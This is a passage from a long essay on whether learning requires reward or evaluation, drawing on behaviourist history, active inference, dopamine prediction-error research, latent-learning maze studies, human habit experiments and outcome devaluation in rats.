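A defender of the third premise can reply that salivating at a bell is useful only because salivating at food was already useful. Godfrey-Smith agrees that natural selection may have supplied the response to food. But any evaluation would then have occurred during the evolution of the animal's ancestors. While the animal learns about the bell, nothing marks the pairing of bell and food as good or bad.

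Another reply is that Hebb's rule is a poor way to learn. It strengthens accidental pairings as readily as reliable ones, and in its plain form it can only strengthen connections. Godfrey-Smith cites a suggestion by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson that the earliest associative learning had this weakness and produced superstitions. Many animals now do better because they respond to whether one event predicts another, not just to whether the two occur together. But this is a reason for a learner to track predictions, and not obviously a reason to track rewards.

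Thorndike did not think that all learning depends on satisfaction. In addition to the law of effect, he proposed a law of exercise, which holds that repeating a response in a situation strengthens the connection between them, other things being equal. He wrote that a trainer who keeps reward and punishment neutral can still teach an animal something by making it do that thing much more often than anything else. Schonberg and Katz, in *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change*, report that people's preferences can also shift without external reinforcement, and suggest that selective attention is involved.

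Defenders of the view that learning needs reward can always answer apparent counterexamples by positing a hidden internal reward. Dennett describes how behaviourists explained latent learning, in which animals seem to learn without a reward, by crediting the animals with a curiosity drive that learning satisfies. Such a drive may sometimes exist, but if the only evidence for the reward is that the animal learned, the claim that learning needs reward is untestable.

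### Whether prediction error is an evaluation

As an alternative to reward, prediction error is more powerful than co-occurrence. When the robot reaches a door sooner than it expected, the error favours changes to its map that would have placed the door closer over other possible changes.

Prediction error is evaluative in a sense, because it ranks predictions and the parameter settings that produced them, but it doesn't rank events. If the robot predicts that it is about to fall down the stairs and then falls, the error is zero, although the fall was a disaster. If it expects an empty cupboard and finds food, the error is large, although the food was welcome. A learner could reduce its prediction errors for years without any information about which events were worth bringing about.

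Sutton accepts part of this. In the same interview he called building a model of the world "an even simpler case" than learning what to do, because the learner makes a prediction and then sees what happens. He argued that language models don't do this when they talk to people, because they don't predict how the other person will respond. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that anyone can ask a model what it expects a user to say next. Either way, Sutton's account allows a learner to be right or wrong about the world before anyone gives it a reward.

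In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that the two kinds of learning differ less than they seem to. He described imitation as reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. Wu and colleagues rewrote supervised fine-tuning in a way that gives this some mathematical support, but their version still needs the worked answer. Describing a label as a reward doesn't make it a judgement of the learner's own attempts.

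### Rewards come after the ability

Rewards can't fully explain learning, even where learning depends on them. In *Learning and Memory*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky points out that the explanation is circular, because a learner has to do something before anyone can reward it for doing it. Pavlov's experiments avoided this difficulty because his animals only had to link new stimuli to behaviour they already had. The psychologist B. F. Skinner showed that animals repeat new actions if a reward follows, but he never explained how brains produce those actions. Minsky thought blind trial and error would take many lifetimes to solve hard problems, which fits the four-door calculation.

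Minsky's objection shows that evaluation is not sufficient for learning, because something has to produce attempts worth evaluating, but it leaves open whether evaluation is necessary. Dennett agrees that generating and testing is inefficient unless the generator already favours promising candidates. He adds that this bias must have come from earlier testing, either in the individual's life or in its evolution. That follows only if all learning is testing. If an animal can learn which things go together by co-occurrence or prediction, it can acquire that knowledge without reward and use it to produce better attempts.

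### Who evaluates the evaluator

An evaluator helps only if it favours the right things, so something has to make it do so. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, observe that if an animal learned how to evaluate, another evaluation must have guided that learning, and so on. To stop the regress, at least one evaluator must be innate.

Researchers tested whether evolution could supply the evaluation that learning requires. Their simulated animals were small neural networks living in worlds with sixteen situations and four actions. Some situations improved an animal's chances of reproducing, while others harmed them. In some of the worlds, the populations evolved evaluators accurate enough for learning to improve behaviour. These evaluators also misrepresented their worlds in systematic ways, and the distortions often helped because they encoded good strategies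 or made important features easier to learn.

Stopping the regress with evolution creates a problem for the third premise. In natural selection, some organisms leave more offspring than others and their genes become more common, but nothing receives a signal. If this produces improvement, as Dennett insists it does, then differences in survival can select useful changes without a signal that ranks outcomes. This is consistent with Dennett's general principle of selection, but that principle does not imply that a learner needs a signal.

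In artificial learners, a designer usually ends the regress by awarding points or choosing a loss. Animals have no designer to do this. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, quotes the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield on what they call the paradox of reward. A video game awards points, but an animal that eats an apple receives only the taste, and has to infer from its sensations how good the apple was. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, a 2025 cognitive science article, places the primary rewards of food and drink inside the body, in signals that arise after swallowing and reflect energy, nutrients and water. These signals also depend on the body's current state and goals. On either account, the organism computes its rewards, and a theory of learning from rewards needs to explain how.

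A fixed evaluator can also stop working well when behaviour changes. Rohde and Di Paolo used simulated evolution to design a two-wheeled robot that approached lights and continuously estimated how well it was doing. The estimate tracked the robot's real distance from the light surprisingly closely, although it rested on a crude rule. It was highest when only the left sensor detected light, middling when both did, and close to zero otherwise. The rule worked because the robot approached every light in the same way and then circled it anticlockwise, which kept the light on its left.

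Rohde and Di Paolo then used the estimate to select which changes to the robot's three sensor-to-motor connections to keep. Light-seeking quickly deteriorated, and after fifty generations the robot was avoiding lights. The signal had been higher for light on the left, which indicated success only as long as the robot behaved as it had before. The experiment shows that a signal can correspond very well to success and still be a bad guide to learning, although a result from one small robot can't show that brains lack separate value systems.

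### The homeostat

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby offered a nearly minimal example of learning from evaluation in the homeostat. According to the introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system*, the machine had a small number of essential variables that had to stay within a safe range. When a change in conditions pushed them out of that range, a higher level of the machine kept resetting the lower level's connections at random until the variables returned to it.

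The homeostat either keeps its present arrangement or tries a new one. It does not compare unsafe arrangements with each other or assign credit to individual connections. It is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a learner needs graded rewards, but not to the idea that a learner needs a test, because the safe range is a test that each arrangement passes or fails.

Such a crude test takes many trials. If one arrangement in twenty is safe, the machine needs twenty random resets on average. If ten connections must all be right at once, and each has an even chance, it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Something must also determine which variables are essential. Ashby could choose them for his machine, while in animals natural selection presumably did this by eliminating lineages that regulated the wrong variables.

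### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference is an attempt to explain behaviour without reward. It developed from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to Berg's summary, the principle is that all self-organizing systems minimize variational free energy, which is an upper limit on surprise. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a system's model gives to what the system observes. A system can reduce surprise by changing its model to fit the world or by acting so that the world fits the model. Someone who expects to feel a cup in their hand, and doesn't, can revise the expectation or reach for the cup.

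The theory replaces reward with a probability for each kind of observation the learner expects to make. At the junction, the robot might expect food with a probability of 0.982 and water with a probability of 0.018. Using natural logarithms, finding food has a surprise of about 0.02 and finding water one of about 4.02, so the robot turns left to avoid surprise. These probabilities are calculated from the original rewards, 10 for food and 6 for water, by raising *e* to the power of each reward and dividing each result by their sum. The difference in surprise is 4, the same as the difference between the rewards.

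The best-known objection is that an organism that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. For example, a robot in a corridor where it sees one of four equally likely sights averages 2 bits of surprise per look, but in a closet that is always dark it has no surprise once it has learned to expect darkness.

Defenders of active inference reply that real organisms don't expect darkness. Animals evolved to be warm and fed, so a room in which they freeze and starve would be very surprising under their model. This answers the objection, but it relies on two senses of "expect". After a month in the closet, the robot has excellent evidence that tomorrow will be dark too, so it will leave only if some of its expectations don't change with the evidence. Those expectations function as an evaluation, because they divide observations into ones to seek and ones to avoid.

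So active inference has mostly renamed evaluation, at least where it explains what organisms pursue. But under the full theory, the learner also favours actions that would reduce its uncertainty, so the same formula gives it reasons to explore and to eat. The environment doesn't need to send a reward. The part of the model that describes corridors and doors can improve through ordinary prediction error, whatever the robot prefers.

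Berg objects to the free energy principle for a different reason. The principle is so broad that it technically applies even to rocks in thermodynamic equilibrium, and he wants a theory that applies only to learners.

### Selecting changes and marking interactions

The premises and the replies to them support one conclusion much better than another: some criterion must select a learner's changes if they are to be improvements more often than chance would allow. Hebb's rule, squared error, the homeostat's safe range and natural selection all provide one. A language model's loss is also such a criterion, so the designer who chose it did build in a standard. But this conclusion is rather weak, because a fixed rule set before the learner has had any experience can meet the requirement.

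The argument doesn't establish the stronger conclusion that something must mark the learner's interactions as good or bad while it learns. A robot can learn distances from a tape measure, and an animal insensitive to reward can learn that food follows a bell. Dennett's elimination argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that a system needs some way of rejecting bad changes.

The stronger conclusion is more plausible for learning what to do. Godfrey-Smith points out that an animal might learn that pressing a lever leads to food and still have no reason to press it. If it could learn only by association, it would have to wait until the lever happened to go down, and then expect food. Spurrett argues similarly in *Affording Affordances* that a creature with several possible actions has to choose among them, and that a system of preferences is a good way to do so.

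However, preferences at the moment of choice are not quite the same as marks during learning. A robot could map both rooms over a hundred trips with no preference for either, then receive one when its designer decides that it should fetch food. It would then turn left at once. The robot needs evaluation to choose, but evaluation may have played no part in what it learned about the rooms.

Haas draws a related distinction between two theses about minds. The weaker one, which she defends, is that minds evaluate things as better or worse as well as represent how they are. Part of her evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and a person's experience alternates between them. People tend to see a picture associated with reward first or for longer. The stronger thesis is that evaluation is fundamental, either because it guides every selection the mind makes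 or because perception and thought depend on it.

She accepts neither form of the stronger thesis. A single exception would refute the claim about every selection, and she expects to find exceptions because evolved minds are untidy. The claim that evaluation is prior becomes very hard to test if its defenders can redescribe all behaviour as maximizing reward. The argument about learning risks the same problem, because no learner could be a counterexample if every rule that selects changes counts as an evaluation.

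### Whether the mark must be felt

Berg holds that the evaluation in learning is identical to valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of experience. He compares this to the identity of heat and molecular motion. He argues that signed evaluation and felt valence have the same structure and effects, so there is no reason to posit two things. He also cites experiments in which changing people's expectations changes how much pain they feel. In one, positive expectations doubled the benefit of a fixed dose of a painkiller, and negative expectations eliminated that benefit.

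These experiments concern people, who already have feelings, so they can't show that the same kind of computation is felt wherever it occurs. Haas describes evaluation in the mind as a mechanical process below the level of the person, and her definition of it doesn't mention feeling.

The sign of the slope is also a problem, because it shows which way to move a parameter, not whether things are going well or badly. The slope of the robot's loss was negative because its estimate of metres per wheel turn was too low. If the designer had stored the same information as wheel turns per metre, the slope would have been positive, even though the robot was making the same mistake.

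The temporal-difference error, which Berg also uses as an example, is a better candidate, because it is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. But Berg describes an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it, and he says its state is negative because its goal is still out of reach. If the agent predicted the penalty correctly, its temporal-difference error is zero, so it would feel bad when it had nothing to learn.

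## What animals learn without reward

Barto noticed that the temporal-difference error resembles the activity of the brain's dopamine cells. In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in detail that these cells signal something very like this error. If so, animal brains contain a physical evaluative signal for learning. Yet rats also learn their way around mazes that contain no food, and they learn to link one sound with another when neither means anything to them.

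These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "learning" can refer to knowledge, habit or choice. A rat may know that the left path leads to the food box. It may also have a habit of turning left, or choose to turn left today because it is hungry. Reward could be necessary for one of these but not the others.

### Dopamine and reward prediction error

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews recordings from rodents and monkeys. Dopamine cells in the midbrain fire a short burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward, and a bigger reward produces a bigger burst. If a light repeatedly comes on before a drop of juice, the burst at the juice gradually shrinks and a burst at the light appears. If the juice then fails to arrive, the cells fire less than usual. The signal is therefore positive, close to zero or negative in the same circumstances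 as the robot critic's error.

Blocking shows that the signal follows errors rather than co-occurrence. In one experiment, monkeys first learned that cue A predicted juice. They then received the same juice after A appeared with a new cue, X, and after two other new cues, B and Y, appeared together. X and Y were equally noticeable and came with the same reward, so an animal that learned by Hebb's rule should have linked both with juice. But the monkeys responded more to Y, and their dopamine cells responded strongly to Y and not at all to X. Because A already predicted the juice, there was no error to drive learning about X.

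Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. Later experiments used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light so that researchers can switch them on or off. When researchers activated rats' dopamine cells as the food arrived after A and X, the rats did learn about X. Another team gave rats two cues that each predicted one food pellet, then presented the cues together and delivered the two pellets the rats would have expected. This gave the rats nothing new to learn, but when the team silenced the dopamine cells as the pellets arrived, the rats later responded less to both cues.

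These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine can cause animals to learn which cues predict reward. But the animals in all of them were learning about reward, so the results don't show whether an animal needs dopamine to learn anything else.

### Mazes without food

In a typical maze experiment of the 1920s, a hungry rat ran once a day through a series of junctions to a food box, and the experimenter counted an error whenever it entered a blind alley. The rats made fewer errors with practice. Stimulus-response psychologists attributed this to stronger connections between what the rat sensed at each junction and the turn it made there. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that the American psychologist Edward Tolman caricatured the rat in this account as responding more and more "helplessly" to one stimulus after another, and argued instead that rats form something like a map.

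In 1929, Hugh Blodgett published the first important evidence that animals can learn without reward. Some of his hungry rats found food at the end of a maze every day, and their errors fell as usual. Others found an empty box, and after a week they were still entering about as many blind alleys as on the first day. Blodgett then put food in the box. Almost immediately, these rats made as few errors as the rats that had received food from the beginning.

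Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with three groups of rats over 17 days. One group found food every day and made steadily fewer errors. A second never found food and improved only a little. The third found no food for ten days, then found it at the end of the run on day 11. On day 12 its errors fell to about the level of the regularly rewarded group. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure of the results, seems to show the late-rewarded rats making slightly fewer errors than the other groups over the last seven days.

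The speed of the change is the main evidence. By day 12, the third group had eaten in the maze once, while the first group had eaten there eleven times. After one meal, a simple temporal-difference learner starting from nothing would have improved only its estimate for the last position before the food, as the robot did on its first trip. The rats improved throughout the maze, so they must have learned much of its layout before they found food there. Tolman's followers called this latent learning. Food affected how the rats used this knowledge, much as the robot that had mapped two rooms turned left as soon as its designer gave it a preference.

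### The search for a hidden reward

Behaviourists replied that a maze without food may still contain rewards. When a rat reached the end, the experimenter lifted it out and took it back to its cage, where it would eventually eat. If rats like leaving a maze or being handled, every run ended with a small reward.

A small reward should produce only a small improvement, so anyone who gives this reply must also explain why errors fell so suddenly once food appeared. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (Philip Jensen, 1957) describes an explanation offered by Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale. During the unrewarded runs, the rat's tendency to take the correct path becomes slightly stronger than its tendency to enter a blind alley. After the rat has found food, the sight of the maze arouses a drive for food, which multiplies both tendencies. Suppose the tendencies have invented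 strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. With a drive of 1, the difference is 0.1, which hardly shows. With a drive of 5, the difference is 0.5, and errors drop even though the rat has learned almost nothing new about where to turn.

This explanation requires rats to improve a little before they find any food, and Jensen reports that they did in a later repetition of Blodgett's experiment, learning to avoid blind alleys during the unrewarded runs. He also thought such experiments lacked proper controls, because rats that eat in the maze differ from the others in hunger as well as reward.

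Jensen's own first experiment, with 21 rats, controlled for the effects of removal and handling. One group explored a maze with six Y-shaped junctions for three hours on each of two days, while the other spent the same time in a smaller maze. Neither maze contained food, and both groups were handled the same way. When the time was up, Jensen lifted each rat out from wherever it was, so removal could not have rewarded the correct path in particular. He then put food in the larger maze and gave every rat sixteen runs in it over four days. The rats that had already explored that maze did better, by a margin that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred.

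Jensen had fed all the rats in the small maze on two earlier days so that they would partly expect food in such places. If this made the larger maze faintly pleasant, as a behaviourist could argue, it would have made the whole maze pleasant, including the blind alleys.

His other two experiments were harder to reconcile with Tolman's theory. In one, also with 21 rats, he closed the blind alleys during exploration, so the rats could follow only the correct path. In the other, with 50 rats, he removed every barrier, which left a network of paths with no dead ends. In both experiments, the explorers did no better than the controls when food appeared. A rat that maps wherever it goes should have benefited from exploring all three mazes. Jensen concluded that the rats in his first experiment had mostly grown tired of the blind alleys and learned to avoid them. Finding no difference among 21 rats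 is weak evidence, but the result with 50 is stronger.

If rats dislike dead ends, every blind alley contains a small punishment, so the maze may still include a hidden evaluation. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Robert Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticized the common claim that these experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. That criticism seems right. The experiments show that rats can learn a great deal without food, and that neither handling nor removal accounts for all of it, but they don't show that the rats were indifferent to everything that happened in the maze.

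They also do not establish what form the rats' knowledge takes. Tolman's best-known evidence for cognitive maps came from a later experiment with the "sunburst" maze, in which rats appeared to choose a shortcut they had never travelled. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies containing 46 experiments, found that only a few reproduced the main result. It concludes that this experiment should not count as evidence of map-based shortcuts, although the broader theory of cognitive maps has other support.

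### Pairing cues that mean nothing

Sensory preconditioning avoids the problem of dead ends, because the animal has no turns to make and nothing to get right or wrong while it learns. The procedure has three phases:

1. A rat hears sound A and then sound B. At other times it hears C and then D. No food follows any of them.
2. The rat receives a food pellet after B and nothing after D.
3. The experimenter plays A and C without food and measures how long the rat spends at the food port.

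Neither A nor C has ever been followed by food. A rat that goes to the port more during A than during C must therefore be using the link between A and B, which it learned before B had any value.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure with 14 rats while recording dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning and choosing actions. They used optical fibres and a protein that glows when dopamine is present. The six rats whose brains were working normally during the final test spent more time at the port during A than during C (p = 0.031, the lowest value this kind of test can give with six animals).

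In the other eight rats, a drug suppressed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, during the final test only. These rats still responded more to B than to D, but did not reliably distinguish A from C. They received the drug after all the training, so it presumably left the link between A and B intact but prevented them from using it. Remembering that B means food therefore seems to depend on partly different brain mechanisms from working out that A leads to B and then to food.

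The newer finding comes from dopamine recordings made during the first phase. All four sounds initially produced a similar rise in dopamine. The rises shrank with repetition, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which came without warning. The decline was therefore probably not just a fading response to novelty.

Two smaller groups helped rule out other explanations. With five new rats, Costa and colleagues reversed the order after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine response to B and D, which had almost vanished, returned at once. With six more rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D were just as familiar as before and still came second, but the response to them rose again. This rise took up to three seconds to develop, perhaps because the rats needed time to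 recognize the wrong sound. So the signal depended on which sound the rat expected, not only on whether it expected one.

The same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors in the second phase, when food came after B. The sounds might therefore have had value from the start, since new information might be rewarding in itself. Costa and colleagues argue against this because the response to A and C fell during the first phase. If the sounds had value, they argue, the response should have grown, as the response to B did once B predicted food. They also cite earlier work in which animals would not work to obtain sounds trained in this way, although they do work for cues that have acquired value.

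A link between dopamine and these errors doesn't prove that the rats learned from them. Among the six control rats, those whose response to the predicted sounds had fallen most also distinguished best between A and C, but six is a small sample for a correlation. The causal evidence comes from earlier experiments with a similar task, in which activating dopamine cells helped learning and suppressing them hindered it. In the final test, the control rats behaved differently towards A and C, yet their dopamine responses to the two sounds were about the same, which fits poorly with this explanation.

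If Costa and colleagues are right, dopamine is evidence of prediction error in general, and reward prediction error is one kind. The presence of dopamine alone would then not show that an animal is evaluating anything. The fibres measured only total brightness, so the recordings can't show how the brain represents which sound was missing or unexpected.

### Predicting one's own actions

An animal can also predict its own actions. The action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action in that situation. If a mouse hears a sound, its brain predicts a left turn with probability 0.5, and it turns left, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Learning from this error makes the turn more predictable and more likely after the same sound, whether or not it led to a reward.

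In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this error in the tail of the striatum, towards the back of the brain. Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, which showed whether the left or the right port would give a reward. The researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum in eleven mice, which then learned more slowly than ten controls and never performed as well. The differences were large, at about 2.0 standard deviations for the fastest rate of learning and 1.7 for the best performance. Removing only the dopamine cells that supply this region had similar effects in nine mice.

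Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the opposite side of its body from the recording site. It did not respond noticeably to the tones or to rewards, even when a reward was larger or smaller than usual. The rise shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound, and changes in speed or turning angle didn't explain this. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, six trained mice made the same movement after a sound that didn't predict it, and the dopamine response increased. In the ventral striatum, which receives reward signals, the response to the new sound was smaller than to the old one, as one would expect if the mice expected less reward after it.

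To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain when the sound favoured a movement to the other side. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that movement. The stimulation did not change the choice on the trial in which it occurred, so it was influencing later choices rather than forcing a movement. The mice also did not prefer a place where they received it. In a free-choice task, stimulating the ventral striatum drew mice to the stimulated port, but stimulating the tail did not.

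The researchers excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, reasoning that the fibres had missed the tail. This is plausible, because dopamine does respond to reward in the region just in front of the tail. But excluding animals for responding to reward makes the recordings weaker evidence that dopamine in the tail doesn't respond to it. The stimulation experiments are stronger evidence because they don't depend on that choice.

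A learner with only action prediction errors can't discover where the rewards are. Suppose a mouse turns left half the time after a high tone and its brain predicts this correctly. The effects of left and right turns on the prediction then cancel on average, as they did for the robot with food behind all four doors. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, while a learner with only reward prediction errors did.

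A simulated learner with both signals learned fastest. Once rewards have taught the mouse to turn left after eight in ten high tones, a prediction of 0.5 for a left turn changes on average in proportion to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prediction therefore climbs towards 0.8 and strengthens the choice the mouse is already making. This matches the results when the researchers briefly silenced cells in the tail of the striatum during training. Silencing them had little effect on beginners, but the effect grew steadily after mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

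In this task, then, a habit needs reward to point it in the right direction, but a signal without value can make it strong. The habit reflects the animal's past rewards only because the animal used to act in pursuit of them. If the action stops being useful, the signal will go on reinforcing it for as long as the animal keeps doing it. (Researchers test for this by making the reward worthless after training.)

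This account may be incomplete, because dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats, such as a puff of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw these responses in some of the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

### Repetition and human habits

Thorndike's law of exercise is hard to test in people because they mostly repeat what has worked. Recent studies have tried to separate the effects of repetition and reward by fitting mathematical models to people's choices.

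In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) had 70 people steer a character across a five-by-five grid 320 times. On each trial, participants had six seconds to make four moves that collected points, and they earned more the closer their total came to a target. The target changed from trial to trial and the layout of points changed every 20 trials, so no route was always best. One route had a grey background throughout and always gave the same average total.

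The model multiplies two weights for each route, one based on its expected reward and one on how often the person has already taken it. Suppose the reward weights are 0.4 for route X and 0.6 for route Y, but the person has taken X three times as often, so the repetition weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The products are 0.3 for X and 0.15 for Y, so the person would choose X two times in three, even though Y has the higher expected reward. This kind of model explained the choices better than models without repetition, and the strength of the bias toward repetition varied considerably from person to person.

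The marked route was among the best on almost 44% of trials, and in half of the blocks it sometimes earned a bonus. Twenty-two participants said they deliberately took it whenever its total was close enough to the target, a sensible way to save effort that would also produce a lot of repetition. Legler and colleagues say they did not set out to test hypotheses about habit formation, and their result is better evidence for a bias in choosing than for a habit in the usual sense.

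Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to habit in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. Sixty people pressed one of four keys to match the position of a target on a screen, with 600 milliseconds to respond. In half of the blocks, the targets repeated the same sequence of twelve positions, but the researchers didn't tell the participants this. Each person went through the sequence about 280 times over two days.

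On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and participants could choose between them. They knew which positions were more likely to give a point (80% for one target and 20% for the other). During the repeating blocks, one of the two targets was always the next in the sequence, but it was the better choice only half the time. This allowed Wagner and colleagues to compare how strongly the sequence and the reward influenced participants' choices.

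They measured habit by counting how often each key had followed a particular pair of keys. If someone had pressed a pair in succession 100 times and followed it with a certain third key 90 of those times, that key had a repetition value of 0.9, regardless of what it had earned. Models in which the habit's influence depended on such counts explained the choices better than models in which habit had a constant strength. Participants relied on the habit when it agreed with their goal and suppressed it when it favored the worse target, even with little more than half a second to respond. Repetition could therefore build the habit, but information about reward still affected whether people acted on it.

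It is unclear what participants learned from the repetition. The order of the targets on the screen nearly always matched the order of the keys, so participants may have learned to press a certain key next, or they may have learned where the next target would appear, which would be knowledge rather than a habit of action. Correct presses also earned points throughout, so participants experienced repetition and reward together, and only the analysis separates them.

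In the first experiment of an earlier study, *The Law of Recency* (Giesen, Schmidt and Rothermund, 2020), 30 students identified the colours of printed words without being rewarded for individual responses. Each word appeared twice as often in two of the colours as in the other two. The words' meaning was irrelevant to the task, but the students responded faster and more accurately to the more common word-colour combinations. The only incentive, a chocolate bar or an ice cream voucher for good performance over the whole session, came too late to strengthen any particular pairing during the experiment.

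But the effect may have come from each word's most recent appearance rather than from accumulated practice. A word in one of its common colours had a 33% chance of having appeared in that colour the last time too, compared with 17% for an uncommon one. When Giesen and colleagues accounted for the last appearance, the advantage of the common combinations disappeared. They propose that a person in a familiar situation retrieves the response from the most recent occasion, which can look like a habit built up over many. Wagner and colleagues' results instead suggest a tendency that depends on the number of repetitions. The tasks are too different to settle the disagreement, since one involved hundreds of passes through a fixed sequence and the other used weak pairings in a 25-minute session.

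## Stored evaluations and stored perceptions

A mouse that turns left for water may know where the water is, may have a stored estimate that turning left is rewarding, or may be acting out of habit. Its behaviour looks the same in all three cases until the water moves or the mouse has had enough to drink.

### Four ways to keep experience

The robot at the junction could also keep its experience in different forms. A record lists what happened on each trip. On trip 41, for example, the robot turned left, passed a green door, found food and received 10 points. A world model condenses many trips into the facts that left leads to food and right leads to water, and a value function condenses them into two numbers, 10 for left and 6 for right. A bare tendency is a probability of turning left, such as 99 in 100.

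| Stored form | A question it can answer | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Record | What colour was the door on trip 41? | Whatever the robot didn't sense or write down |
| World model | Where is the water? | The individual trips |
| Value function | How much better is left than right? | What is in either room |
| Bare tendency | Which way should the robot turn? | How good either turn is |

The robot can work out each form in the table from the one above it, provided it also knows what food and water are worth, but not from the one below it. An estimate of 6 for the right-hand room could mean water worth 6 on every trip, or food worth 10 on six trips in ten and an empty room on the rest. If food then drops in value from 10 to 2, the estimate should stay at 6 in the first case and fall to 1.2 in the second, but a robot that kept only the 6 can't tell which case it is in.

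Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe stored values as "free-floating" for this reason. In the standard terms they use, a model-based learner calculates values from a world model when it needs them, while a model-free learner looks up values it has built up from past rewards.

### When food loses its value

Suppose the robot is no longer hungry, so food is worth 2 to it, while water is still worth 6. A robot with a world model checks what each turn leads to, values each outcome by its current needs, and turns right toward the water on its next trip.

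A robot that stored only values still has a value of 10 for left, so it turns left and receives 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, it corrects a tenth of the error on each trip, and after *n* trips its estimate is 2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ. The estimate is 6.25 after six trips and 5.83 after seven, so the robot goes left seven times before it turns right.

If the robot then becomes hungry again and the value of food returns to 10, the world-model robot goes left again. The other robot has stored values of 5.83 for left and 6 for right, so it keeps turning right and never corrects its estimate for left. A robot corrects an estimate that is too high by acting on it and getting less reward than expected, but an estimate that is too low can last forever unless the robot explores.

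A robot with only a tendency may take longer still. Suppose it initially turns left 99 times in 100 and learns by plain REINFORCE, without a baseline. Every trip to the left still earns 2 points, which makes left slightly more likely. Only the rare trips to the right can make right more likely.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson put rats in much the same position in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and also received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

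Withholding the food is essential because a rat with only a stored value could otherwise have relearned that value during the test, as the robot did in seven trips. Without food, both groups had the same experience of the lever, so a stored value for pressing should have been the same in both. The rats must have stored which food the lever produced.

Adams reported in 1982 that after much longer training, rats went on pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. This could mean that they had come to rely on a stored value or a tendency. Dayan and Berridge explain why an animal might switch this way. A world model makes good use of a few trials, so it is the better guide at first, but calculating from it is laborious and error-prone. Stored values need more trials to become accurate, but can then be used immediately.

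The switch to habit is less dependable than textbooks once suggested. Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats to press a lever only while a signal was present, and devaluing the food weakened their pressing after 4, 22 and even 66 sessions. The evidence from people is also weak. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) counts only one laboratory study that produced habits in people through long training, and two larger studies failed to reproduce its result.

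Devaluation also can't separate a stored value from a bare tendency to respond, because neither includes a representation of the food. Researchers often call both habits. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, note that a habit, as classically defined, links a situation directly to a response, whereas a model-free learner links the situation to an estimate of past reward. Nebe and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying how often people made a choice separately from how much that choice earned. More frequent choices produced stronger habits, even in a task with no external reward, and the strength of these habits was largely unrelated to measures based on stored values.

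### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Adams and Dickinson's rats had a bad experience with the food before the test. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested rats whose needs had changed but who had not yet experienced the outcome in their new state.

Twelve rats were fitted with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the rat then received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a control lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

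The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other levers as before. Later that day, the rats tasted the salt solution and liked it, but this did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when their salt levels were normal, the lever no longer attracted them.

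A stored value can't explain this, because everything the rats had experienced after the salt lever was unpleasant. The lever's value should have stayed negative until they tasted salt in their new state. They must have stored the fact that the lever meant salt, and something in their brains must have made salt attractive once their bodies lacked it.

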